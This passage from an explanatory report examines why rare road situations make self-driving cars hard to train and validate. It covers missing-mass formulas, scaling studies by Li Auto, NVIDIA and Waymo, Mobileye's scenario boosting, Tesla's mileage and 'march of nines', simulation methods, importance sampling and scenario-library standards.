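Given a shape for the tail, it is possible to calculate how fast the missing mass falls. Suppose the i-th most common type has probability proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. A smaller b means a heavier tail. After n samples, the developer has probably seen the types with a probability above 1/n and probably missed those below it. The dividing line falls at a rank of about n^(1/b). Adding up the probabilities of all the types beyond that rank gives:

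missing mass ≈ constant × n^(−(b−1)/b)

Hutter derived this result in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) for a learner that only memorizes what it has seen. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), Novikov gives a short proof and the constant, and notes that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had found the same formula independently.

With b = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so halving the missing mass takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much. With Novikov's constant, about 7% of encounters would still be of an unseen type after a million samples, and 1.7% after a billion. With b = 2, only 0.07% of encounters would be of an unseen type after a million samples.

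The missing mass shrinks much faster when the tail is light. If there are only K types, all equally likely, it is about e^(−n/K), so going from 1% to 0.01% takes only twice the data. With b = 1.25, the same improvement would take ten billion times the data. If there are infinitely many types and each is half as likely as the one before, the missing mass falls roughly as 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. An endless list of rare situations therefore doesn't make coverage hopeless unless their probabilities fall off slowly.

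Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose b = 1.25 to illustrate a heavy tail and did not measure it from traffic. A power law may also hold only over a certain range. Hutter tested the formula on the words of a book, where more than half the distinct words appeared only once. The power law fitted reasonably well, but with enough data the error fell faster than predicted because the book had a finite vocabulary. There may also be a finite number of kinds of road hazard, but the error would fall faster for this reason only once a fleet had driven far enough to meet the rarest ones that matter.

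A developer also cannot easily infer the tail of situations from a model's error curve. Novikov shows that the same power-law curve can come from a heavy tail of situations, from a mixture of learners with different speeds, or from the way the training algorithm reduces some components of the error faster than others. Researchers have measured driving models' error falling as a power of the amount of training data, but unseen situations are only one possible explanation.

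### Noise from ordinary driving

Seeing a situation once may not be enough to learn it. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that a network trained by imitation learns rare situations much more slowly than it encounters them. Both work at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They attribute this slow learning to the combination of a heavy tail and many road scenes that allow more than one good action. For example, a driver behind a slow lorry may overtake or wait, but the training data record only what that driver did.

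In one mathematical model, 90% of the examples are of a common type with two equally correct answers, and each example shows one of them, chosen at random. The other 10% are of rare types, each with one correct answer, and the frequencies of these types follow a power law with exponent b. A network with one hidden layer learns from the examples by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example.

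Take a rare type with probability p. Over T training steps it comes up about pT times, and each time it pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT. The common examples push too. Even a network that already gives both correct answers a probability of one half gets a correction each time, because the recorded answer is always one or the other. These pushes cancel on average, but they add up to a random walk whose size grows as √T. If inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each random push falls along the direction that matters for the rare type. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore:

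pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

For the network to learn the type, this ratio has to reach some constant, which takes about 1/(dp²) steps. A type that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much training to learn, although encountering it once takes only about ten times as long, since that time grows as 1/p. With the power-law tail, the error falls as T^(−(b−1)/(2b)), where the exponent is half the one for the missing mass.

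| Tail exponent b | Exponent for the missing mass | Data needed to halve it | Exponent in the Mobileye result | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.8 times | 0.33 | 8 times |

These numbers are weaker evidence against imitation learning than they appear, because the slowdown applies only to types with p below about 1/d. With d = 1,000, a type that comes up once in a million examples needs about a billion steps. With d = 1,000,000, it needs about a million, which is roughly how many it takes to encounter the type once. The appendix also gives order-of-magnitude estimates rather than a full proof. In the ideal solution it describes, the hidden units that handle rare examples switch off when a common one appears, so common examples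 would no longer disturb them. The random-walk argument must therefore describe an earlier phase of training, and the appendix doesn't establish how long that phase lasts.

The halved exponent looks like a property of gradient descent on shared weights, and a different training method might avoid it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the slowdown as an information-theoretic limit, which would mean that the data lack the necessary information, but Hutter's results suggest otherwise. When he gave his memorizing learner noisy labels, the exponent for a power-law tail stayed the same, and the noise only added an error term that shrinks faster. His learner keeps a separate record for each situation, so ambiguity in one doesn't affect the others.

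Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They published the piece as opinion on Mobileye's website, and it ends by directing readers to Meteor, Mobileye's way around the problem. They conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, but offer no proof. The mechanism is plausible, and a similar one appears in work by researchers with no such product to sell.

### The curse of rarity

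Training a neural network involves calculating, for each sample in a batch, how a change in the weights would affect performance, then averaging the results. This average, called the gradient, determines the next adjustment to the weights. Suppose only a fraction ρ of samples carry any information about safety. The others contribute nothing on average, but their variation hides the signal. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of the ordinary gradient is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with only the informative samples. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, and most batches would contain no informative sample.

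The signal also shrinks in proportion to ρ, so detecting it takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ². This is the same quadratic penalty as in the Mobileye model, but here it doesn't depend on ambiguous actions. Liu and Feng make the idealized assumptions that ordinary driving contributes exactly zero to the average gradient and that the size of a sample's contribution is unrelated to whether the sample is dangerous. They consider the second assumption most realistic at the start of training, when the weights are random, and say that neither has to hold exactly.

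The curse of rarity gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from. Rarity also makes safety harder to measure, which is why the RAND mileages were so large. Liu and Feng add that common cases may outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one for perception systems, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

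Liu and Feng regard the shape of the tail as "not essential" and rarity as the real problem. This conflicts less with Koopman's argument than it seems to, because rarity and the shape of the tail create separate difficulties. Even a single, fully described type of hazard would provide very little learning signal if it came up once in a million samples. The shape of the tail determines how many hazards a developer has yet to discover.

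The distinction matters because developers can do much to offset the rarity of a hazard they know about. They can collect, stage or simulate examples and train on them much more often than they occur in traffic. Novikov works out the best mix of training examples for a learner that masters a situation the first time it sees it. If four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of traffic, 20 examples drawn in those proportions cover 97.6% of traffic on average, while 20 drawn with equal probability from each situation cover 99.7%. With only two examples, proportional sampling does better than equal sampling, and the best policy leaves out the two rarest situations. Novikov weights situations by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do, so a developer who accounted for harm might well include the rare ones.

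Picking out the right samples is itself difficult. An earlier version of the argument, Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explains that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can compare what worked with what didn't. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may also be ordinary driving from which the network learns nothing. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, propose training a predictor of dangerous moments in stages, with rare events making up more of the data at each stage. They report that existing predictors tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss real dangers. None of these methods can oversample a type of hazard that nobody has thought of.

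### From unseen to unsafe

The missing mass is a statement about a data set, and a car's safety depends on what it does. If U is the missing mass, the chance that a car mishandles its next situation is:

U × (failure rate in new situations) + (1 − U) × (failure rate in familiar ones)

Hutter's learner always fails in new situations and never in familiar ones, so its failure rate equals the missing mass. He calls this learner totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning. Novikov also acknowledges that his model leaves out generalization and the transfer of skills.

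Suppose instead that 2% of odd encounters are of a new type, and that a car mishandles one in 1,000 of these and one in 20,000 of the familiar ones. Familiar situations then cause about 70% of its failures. With b = 1.25, a developer who collected 32 times as much data would halve the missing mass but reduce failures by only 14%. Making the car ten times better at new situations would reduce failures by 26% without extra coverage. These rates are invented, but they show why we can't judge a car's safety from the tail alone. Safety depends just as much on the failure rate in new situations, which we can't measure by counting types.

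*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses how deep networks generalize from data built up by rules, as a grammar builds sentences from words, where some rules are much rarer than others. When the task was to classify the data, the error followed a power law with the same exponent as in the memorizing models. When the task was to predict the next element in a sequence, the network still needed more data to learn rare rules and couldn't deduce them from common ones, but the rare rules affected only the level at which the error finally settled and left the exponent unchanged. If driving is similar, a network might handle new combinations of rules it has learned and still fail when a scene depends on a rule it has hardly met. Whether driving resembles either of these artificial tasks is an open question.

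A car can also fail in situations it has met before. If the hypothetical car that copies its neighbours had met a few green arrows in training, a count of types would mark them as covered, even though the car could still get them wrong. Retraining can also undo earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Novikov's model, if a learner masters a situation with probability w on meeting it and loses a mastered situation with probability u, its coverage levels off at w/(w + u), however much data it gets. With w = 0.9 and u = 0.01, that limit is 98.9%.

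All these formulas also assume that the list of situations and their frequencies stay fixed. Koopman objects that the world is always changing, and many of his examples are local: chairs that residents leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, road closures for foot races, and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. A fleet that moves to a new city meets types of situations that its old data never contained. When something new appears on the roads, a larger fleet will meet it sooner, regardless of how much old data it has. If a new hazard comes up once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will take about ten weeks to meet it, and a fleet ten times larger will take about one. The missing mass then depends on how quickly the fleet discovers new situations compared with how quickly the roads change.

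A new situation need not be dangerous if the car recognises it as new and slows down or asks for help. Koopman's 2018 summary called for cars that could both detect a surprise and handle it well. In 2026 he still considered detection far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in the situations for which they have the least training.

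## Whether more driving data keeps reducing errors

Theory predicts that extra data will reduce errors slowly if the distribution of rare situations has a heavy tail. Developers can test this with scaling studies. They also choose which driving data to keep, and this choice can matter as much as the amount.

### From the road to the training set

A car with several cameras records far more video than it can upload, so engineers set triggers, which are conditions that make the car save and upload a short clip. Common triggers include hard braking and a driver taking over from the software. Another trigger uses shadow mode, in which a driving model runs without controlling the car while a person drives. The car saves a clip whenever the model would have done something clearly different from the driver. Engineers search the uploaded clips for similar cases, label them, add them to the training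 set and retrain the model. If the new version passes its tests, they release it, and the cars begin collecting clips of its mistakes.

Shadow mode cannot catch a mistake that the driver and the model share. A driver who doesn't notice a hazard won't brake for it, so the car may not save a clip. The hypothetical car that moves off when its neighbours do would agree with its driver at nearly every junction, so it would rarely trigger a recording. Even collecting the right clips doesn't guarantee that the error will be fixed, as Waymo's collection of school-bus data in Austin showed.

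Companies measure the size of this effort differently. Mobileye reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles and an archive of millions of hours. Tesla's public counter passed 18 billion miles with Full Self-Driving engaged in November 2026, including about 7.2 billion on city streets, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The counter adds up trip distances that cars send when they park, under both old and new software, and doesn't show how much video Tesla keeps or trains on. Waymo's main scaling study used 5.6 million miles driven with a human at the wheel and none of the company's driverless miles.

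### What the scaling studies measured

Scaling studies usually start with an open-loop test. The model receives a recorded scene and outputs a path for the next few seconds, and researchers measure how far this path is from the one the human driver took. The model's output does not affect what it receives next.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto to train one design on up to 4 million driving demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. The average error fell in proportion to n^(−0.188), where n is the number of demonstrations. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

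Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used 16 to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries. Their error fell faster at first, but towards a floor:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × n^(−0.396)

Here n is in hours, and the error is scaled to equal 1 at 16 hours. At 8,192 hours the formula gives about 0.58. Naumann and colleagues calculate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%, because the formula has a floor. These forecasts may be optimistic, since an earlier fit to the smaller data sets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

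The floor depends partly on the network. A larger one, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller network's best accuracy after only about 3,000 hours. Data and model size therefore have to grow together, and Waymo's researchers studied how. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving to predict the movements of eight road users over 11 seconds. They measured a loss, which is high when the model considered the movements that actually followed improbable, and described it as:

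L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. For a computing budget C, the best N grew as C^0.63 and the best D as C^0.44. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore train a model about four times larger on nearly three times as many examples. At the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed far more data relative to its size.

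The three studies agree that open-loop error keeps falling, but they disagree about closed-loop tests:

| Study | Largest data set | Open-loop error | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Auto | 30,000 hours | Falls as n^(−0.188) | Safety and comfort scores rise quickly, then slow between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |
| NVIDIA | 8,192 hours | Falls as n^(−0.396) towards a floor | Distance between failures stops growing after 256 hours of data, at about 1 km |
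| Waymo | 447,000 hours | Falls towards a constant as computing power grows | Failures also fall towards a constant as computing power grows |

NVIDIA's closed-loop result comes from only two highway scenarios with little traffic, in which a failure meant leaving the drivable area. The simulator's images may also have differed from the real footage in the training set, although altering the training images to reduce the difference did not help. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute the plateau to compounding errors in imitation learning.

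Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models of different designs. This can't explain the plateaus at Li Auto and NVIDIA, where researchers kept the design fixed and changed the amount of data. A likelier reason Waymo's results differ is that its models receive a processed description of lanes, traffic lights and road users, so errors in simulated camera images can't affect them. Waymo also increased model size along with the amount of data. Its measure of failure is unusual as well. It counted a run as failed if the car crashed or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had, so fewer failures need not mean fewer crashes.

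Results from 2026 suggest that training method matters more than the number of recordings in closed-loop tests. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a network trained by imitation stopped improving at about 20,000 recorded scenes. A network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation made more progress towards its goals after only 1,000 scenes and had far fewer collisions. The simulator left out scenes with traffic lights, so neither network faced signalled junctions.

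*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested retraining driving models on their own failures. One was AutoVLA, which takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. Open-loop retraining raised its rate of pedestrian collisions in closed-loop tests from 35.6% to 74.9%. Two rounds of closed-loop retraining then reduced the rate to 12.3%. Another model, LAW, initially avoided collisions in 96.7% of cases, but only because it braked unnecessarily every time. After five rounds of open-loop retraining, it almost never braked unnecessarily, but it avoided collisions in only 79.1% of cases. Developers who judged either model on a single open-loop score could easily have released the wrong version.

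Developers can also extract more from existing recordings. Most driving models learn only from the path the human took, which contains far less information than the camera footage. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) calls this a "supervision deficit" and reports that models gain more from extra data when they also learn to predict how the scene will develop. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that for a network that generates driving video, repeated passes over the same recordings worked about as well as new ones. But the study measured average video error, and repetition can't add hazards that the recordings lack.

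### Whether the gains reach rare situations

An average error can hide large differences between situations. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of NVIDIA's data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. After training on all 8,192 hours, the smaller network's predicted position three seconds ahead was off by 0.88 metres in lane keeping, 1.54 in lane changes and 1.73 in turns. As the data grew, predictions also improved more slowly for lane changes than for lane keeping, and improvement in turns began to level off near the full 8,192 hours. These are all everyday manoeuvres, so they show only a mild form of the problem.

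Developers can reduce errors much more efficiently by adding examples of the scenes their model handles badly. Zheng and colleagues chose two such types of scene, both involving moves between main roads and side roads, and increased their share of the training data while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. Increasing the examples of one type from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced its error by 32.9%, and increasing those of the other from 643 to 2,569 reduced its error by 22.8%. The roughly 17,000 examples added for the first type were less than 1% of the total. By the study's overall scaling law, reducing the average error by as much would take about eight times as many demonstrations of every kind.

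More data also improved performance in some situations missing from the training set. Zheng and colleagues removed every example of two types of scene, steering round an obstacle at highway speed and queuing to turn, and then tested the model on them. With 50,000 demonstrations, it did worse on these than on similar scenes it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap had closed, and it did better on the highway scenes than on the familiar ones. The model had seen fast driving and obstacle avoidance separately and could apparently combine them, which supports the hope that a system doesn't need an example of every combination. However, the test was open-loop, and the new scenes only required blending familiar actions, whereas in Koopman's example of the worker holding a stop sign, the car has to notice that a familiar sign means something different.

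If extra examples of each kind have a declining value, a developer can calculate which to add next. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide driving clips into groups, for instance by city, and estimate the gain from adding n clips of group i as:

gain = aᵢ(1 − e^(−n/τᵢ))

aᵢ is the most the group can contribute, and τᵢ sets how soon its contribution runs out. The method repeatedly picks a clip from the group with the largest predicted gain, and it matched the results of training on the full set while using 42% fewer clips. But it maximizes an overall driving score, so a deadly hazard that appears in very few test scenes would hardly affect what it picks.

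Generated data has a similar limit. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts ordinary single-camera videos into the multi-camera recordings that driving models need, and reports better closed-loop driving in rare events. The benefit depended on how closely the source videos resembled the target situations, and adding more unrelated video was a poor substitute.

The evidence is less encouraging for the moments just before a collision. Jeon and colleagues examined what information about other vehicles their networks encoded. With more training data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. Near-collisions were at least common enough to study. For rarer events, such as a motorcyclist falling onto the road, measuring how errors change with more training data would require many recordings of the event for testing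 alone.

### Scenario boosting

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses the fallen motorcyclist to argue that developers should stop minimizing average loss. If a rider lying in the road appears in one scene in a million, a loss of 0.9 in every such scene adds less than a millionth to the average.

An older technique called boosting concentrates on the examples a model gets wrong, in effect minimizing the worst loss. In driving data the worst example is often a labelling mistake, and training harder on it does damage. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead minimize the worst average loss over named scenarios:

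min_θ max_{s ∈ S} E_{(x,y) ~ G(s)} [loss(f_θ(x), y)]

S is the set of scenarios, and G(s) supplies variations of scenario s, each with an input x and a correct output y. Averaging over the variations (E) limits the effect of a single bad label. Taking the maximum over scenarios makes their frequency irrelevant, so the fallen rider counts at the full 0.9. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce this maximum, then looks for the new worst scenario.

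Meteor, an agent built around a vision-language model, searches for the causes of perception errors. In one of Mobileye's examples, a perception model gives too little weight to some pedestrians, and Meteor hypothesizes that the model relies on the head, torso and legs being visible together. It searches the archive for "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", then runs the perception model on the results. If the loss on those clips is significantly above average, Meteor treats the hypothesis as confirmed and sends the clips to training. When real clips are scarce, a companion tool, Genario, generates photorealistic variations. Meteor ignores failures that don't recur. Mobileye calls unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions "black swans" and considers it unrealistic to train against them.

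Neither of Mobileye's two accounts gives a failure rate before and after this process, or compares it with simply collecting more data. The Li Auto experiment supports the idea that a few thousand well-chosen examples can correct a known weakness, but it did not test how well an agent finds weaknesses by itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also estimate somewhat worse returns from simply collecting more data than the driving studies do. They calculate that with a scaling exponent of 0.1, reducing the loss from one in 100 to one in a million would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. With Li Auto's exponent, it would take about 10²¹ times as much, which is still infeasible.

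They conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". But their method treats a failure as reproducible only if the agent can name it, and the worst case among named failures sets no limit on the unnamed ones. Meteor starts from the model's failures on recorded data, so it has no starting point for a hazard that no car has recorded. The black swans still cause crashes, and if there are enough different kinds, they could make up much of the remaining risk even though no single kind is worth training on.

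The original problem can recur within a named scenario, because the scenario can contain rare cases of its own. If 1% of the clips under "person holding a stop sign" show a worker with a loose pole, a model that fails on all of them can still have a good average for the scenario.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe copying the surrounding drivers as the classic shortcut in stop-or-go decisions. Meteor could find this fault if the archive contained clips of cars waiting beside a lane with a green arrow and the agent's hypothesis included the arrow. If the hypothesis were "busy junction at a red light" instead, most of the retrieved clips would show the model behaving correctly. Meteor would then reject the explanation and might classify a systematic fault as random.

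### The march of nines

Tesla's approach relies more on the size of its fleet. Elon Musk raised his estimate of the miles needed for safe unsupervised driving from 6 billion to 10 billion, according to Electrek, and Tesla's cars have since passed both. The argument for scale doesn't depend on either number, because a larger fleet meets new hazards sooner and supplies more clips for a targeted search, and larger networks learn more from each hour. The published studies also used far less data than Tesla could. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 18 billion miles is 600 million hours, more than a thousand times Waymo's data set. Outsiders can't tell whether the measured curves continue that far.

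Tesla's crash figures show improvement but can't establish whether more driving data keeps reducing errors. When the total distance driven with Tesla's supervised system was near 10 billion miles, Electrek reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system engaged. By October 2026, the total was 16.7 billion miles and the rate was one major collision per 6.0 million miles, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. The total had grown by two-thirds and the distance between collisions by 13%. A human supervised those miles, the software changed over the period, and each figure covers a rolling twelve months, so recent progress shows up slowly. Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles by December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, though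 it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. Karpathy thinks every nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three in his five years there, and he expects many more will be needed. This is why demonstrations don't impress him. He had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the problem was nearly solved.

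Suppose a demonstration car crashes on one in ten trips of 10 miles, or once every 100 miles. Tesla estimates that American drivers average about 660,000 miles between major collisions, so the car would need nearly four more nines of reliability to match them. At Karpathy's pace, that would take six to ten years.

The march of nines, usually cited as a warning, is far more optimistic than the scaling laws. If failures fell in line with Li Auto's open-loop error, each nine would take about 200,000 times as much data as the one before. Tesla's total mileage would double in a little over a year at its current rate, and even at one doubling a year, a nine would take almost 18 years. The comparison is rough because open-loop error measures displacement from a human driver's path, which is a poor measure of crashes. But if Karpathy is right about the pace at Tesla, most of the gain must have come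 from sources other than mileage, such as better networks, better training methods and a deliberate search for failures.

Karpathy's estimate is an engineer's recollection, and he was unsure whether it was two nines or three. The pace may also vary. Freedom Bunker's *Can Robotaxis Save The Economy?* (2026) repeats a claim that version 15 of Tesla's software reduced critical interventions by a factor of 25, which would be more than one nine in a single release. That would be remarkable if it held up, but drivers intervene when they judge that something is about to go wrong, and many of those situations would not have ended in a crash without the intervention. Karpathy still considers Tesla's strategy more scalable than Waymo's.

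## What simulation and scenario libraries can establish

A fleet meets dangerous situations only occasionally, and every software update weakens the evidence from its earlier miles. In simulation, developers can stage a dangerous situation as often as they like without endangering anyone, and run each new version through the same situations as the last. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of simulated driving, many times what its cars have driven on public roads. The value of those simulated miles as evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches real traffic and on who chooses the situations.

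### Replayed, reactive and generated traffic

The simplest method, log replay, plays back a recorded drive with new software controlling the car. Engineers can edit the recording, for instance by moving a parked van or making a pedestrian step out a second earlier. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the new software brakes where the recorded car did not, the vehicle behind drives into the car, and the simulator counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

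Reactive simulation replaces the recorded paths with models of drivers. One common model, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) tested several planning programs on the same 2,201 roadwork scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic. One program had a collision rate of 51.8% in replayed traffic and 39.1% in reactive traffic. Another had a rate of 4.3% in both but made little progress along the road. The first program's true rate could lie outside the range between its two figures, because real drivers react to other vehicles but are sometimes distracted by their phones, which the Intelligent Driver Model doesn't simulate.

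The planning programs in these tests received the correct position of every object, so they could not fail by overlooking one. To test perception as well, a simulator must produce what the cameras and lidar would have recorded. One technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a cloud of translucent coloured blobs to the recorded images and then draws the scene from a new viewpoint. According to Waymo, such reconstructions break down when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured areas such as the far side of a parked lorry.

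A driving world model is a neural network that generates sensor data and responds to the car's steering and braking. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as images. Engineers can control the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, and can change the weather or create a whole scene with a written prompt. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Wayve, a British developer, has a similar model, GAIA-2 (2025), that generates video for several camera views at once.

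World models can vary a scene far more than replay can, but it is harder to know whether the result is accurate. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo's model must have learned from the company's own recordings how laser pulses reflect. Those recordings presumably include few elephants and little deep water, so the lidar image of a flood is partly an extrapolation. Waymo's announcement includes convincing clips but no measurements of whether the car behaves the same in a generated flood as in a real one. Someone also has to think of a scenario before the model can generate it.

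Unlike raw mileage, simulation also lets engineers separate things that nearly always occur together. They could give the neighbouring lane a green arrow, keep the car's own light red and see whether the car sets off. This would expose the hypothetical car that copies its neighbours. A world model that generated traffic without such instructions would seldom expose it, because the model learned from videos in which neighbouring cars usually move at the same time.

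Developers can also get more scenes from ordinary dashcam videos. Ghosh and colleagues converted such videos into 4,244 replayable scenes of roadworks in 17 American cities. To find faulty reconstructions, they replayed the human driver's own path in each scene. The drivers had all finished their journeys without incident, so a low driving score suggested an error in the reconstruction or the map. For testing, they used the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100. But an accurate recording can also score badly if the scene requires unusual driving. Human paths scored only 85 in an existing set of difficult scenes recorded by a properly instrumented fleet. A filter like this may therefore discard some of the strangest scenes along with the faulty ones.

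### Accelerated testing

Estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes 96 failures in random simulation, just as it does in road testing. If a car fails in one encounter in a million, the developer needs about 96 million simulated encounters.

Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur in traffic and then correcting for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate over N runs is:

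(1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × fail(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in run i and 0 otherwise. An encounter x comes up with probability q(x) and has weight p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes p(x), as it would in random sampling. The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero wherever the car can fail.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is violent, meaning that another vehicle swerves into the lane at very short range. If the car crashes in 1% of violent cut-ins and in no others, its overall failure rate is one in a million. If the tester makes half of all runs violent, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and one run in 200 ends in a crash. Reaching 96 crashes then takes about 19,000 runs, roughly 5,000 times fewer than before.

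The saving depends on the tester being right about which cut-ins are dangerous. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that makes it crash in one ordinary cut-in in a million, which doubles its true failure rate. About 9,500 of the 19,000 runs are ordinary, so the chance of seeing this fault is only about 1%. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate is about half the true rate, with an apparent margin of error of 20%. In a test that reveals the fault, a single crash with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly 50 times too high. The estimate would be correct on average over many such tests, but a developer runs only one.

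Choosing q is much harder when many vehicles each make many decisions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make the choice. The background vehicles normally behave as real drivers do, but at a critical moment one of them may become more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre. If real drivers would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the simulated driver does so once in ten, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

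Restricting these changes to critical moments keeps the estimate stable. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision in it, and a product of hundreds of ratios can vary enormously. Where the simulated driver behaves naturally, the ratio is 1 and leaves the weight unchanged.

The simulated drivers also have to learn which manoeuvres are dangerous, and this training suffers from the curse of rarity because most moments in traffic are uneventful. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They report that testing in the resulting environment is 10³ to 10⁵ times as efficient as testing in simulated natural traffic. A test that takes 96 million runs in natural traffic would then take between about 1,000 and 96,000 runs.

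They also tested a physical car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic for the car to react to. This tests the car's decisions and its actual braking and steering. It is a weaker test of perception, because simulated vehicles don't reflect light or laser pulses.

The speed-up compares two ways of estimating a crash rate in the same model of traffic, so it does not show how well the model matches the road. According to CCAT (2023), a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, the data behind the simulations of the urban track came from instrumented intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Rare manoeuvres are the hardest to model accurately. If one cut-in in 10,000 is violent, a researcher needs about 960,000 recorded cut-ins to estimate that rate to within 20%. If the model uses one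 in 10,000 but the true figure is three in 10,000, the car's estimated crash rate will be too low by a factor of three, however many simulations are run.

An even more basic limit is that the estimate omits any failure the generator cannot produce. Suppose the simulated failure rate is one in a million encounters, but one real encounter in 10,000 is of a kind the simulator cannot generate, and the car fails in 5% of those. Its true failure rate is about six in a million. Running more simulations would only make the developer more certain of the wrong figure. Importance sampling therefore solves the problem of rare encounters whose probabilities are known, but developers need other evidence about encounters the simulator cannot generate.

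### How engineers build a scenario library

Random traffic is one source of tests, and a scenario library is another. Much of the vocabulary for building libraries comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation that ran from 2016 to 2019. It describes a scene in six layers:

1. the shape and surface of the road
2. roadside structures, such as signs and barriers
3. temporary changes, such as roadworks
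4. vehicles, people and other movable objects
5. weather and light
6. digital information, such as map data and radio messages

Engineers then add detail in stages. An abstract scenario describes what happens, such as a vehicle in the next lane moving in front of the car. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres, and preferably the probability of each value. A simulator can run only a concrete scenario, which fixes every parameter at one value.

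The international standard ISO 34502 (2022) turns this into a procedure for evaluating safety. It groups hazards by the part of driving they disturb. Glare is a perception hazard, a cut-in is a traffic hazard, and a gust of wind is a vehicle control hazard. The test is whether the car avoids crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. Japan's carmakers had already used a similar approach to sort motorway traffic hazards into 24 types, by combining three kinds of road section, two manoeuvres by the car and four by the vehicles around it.

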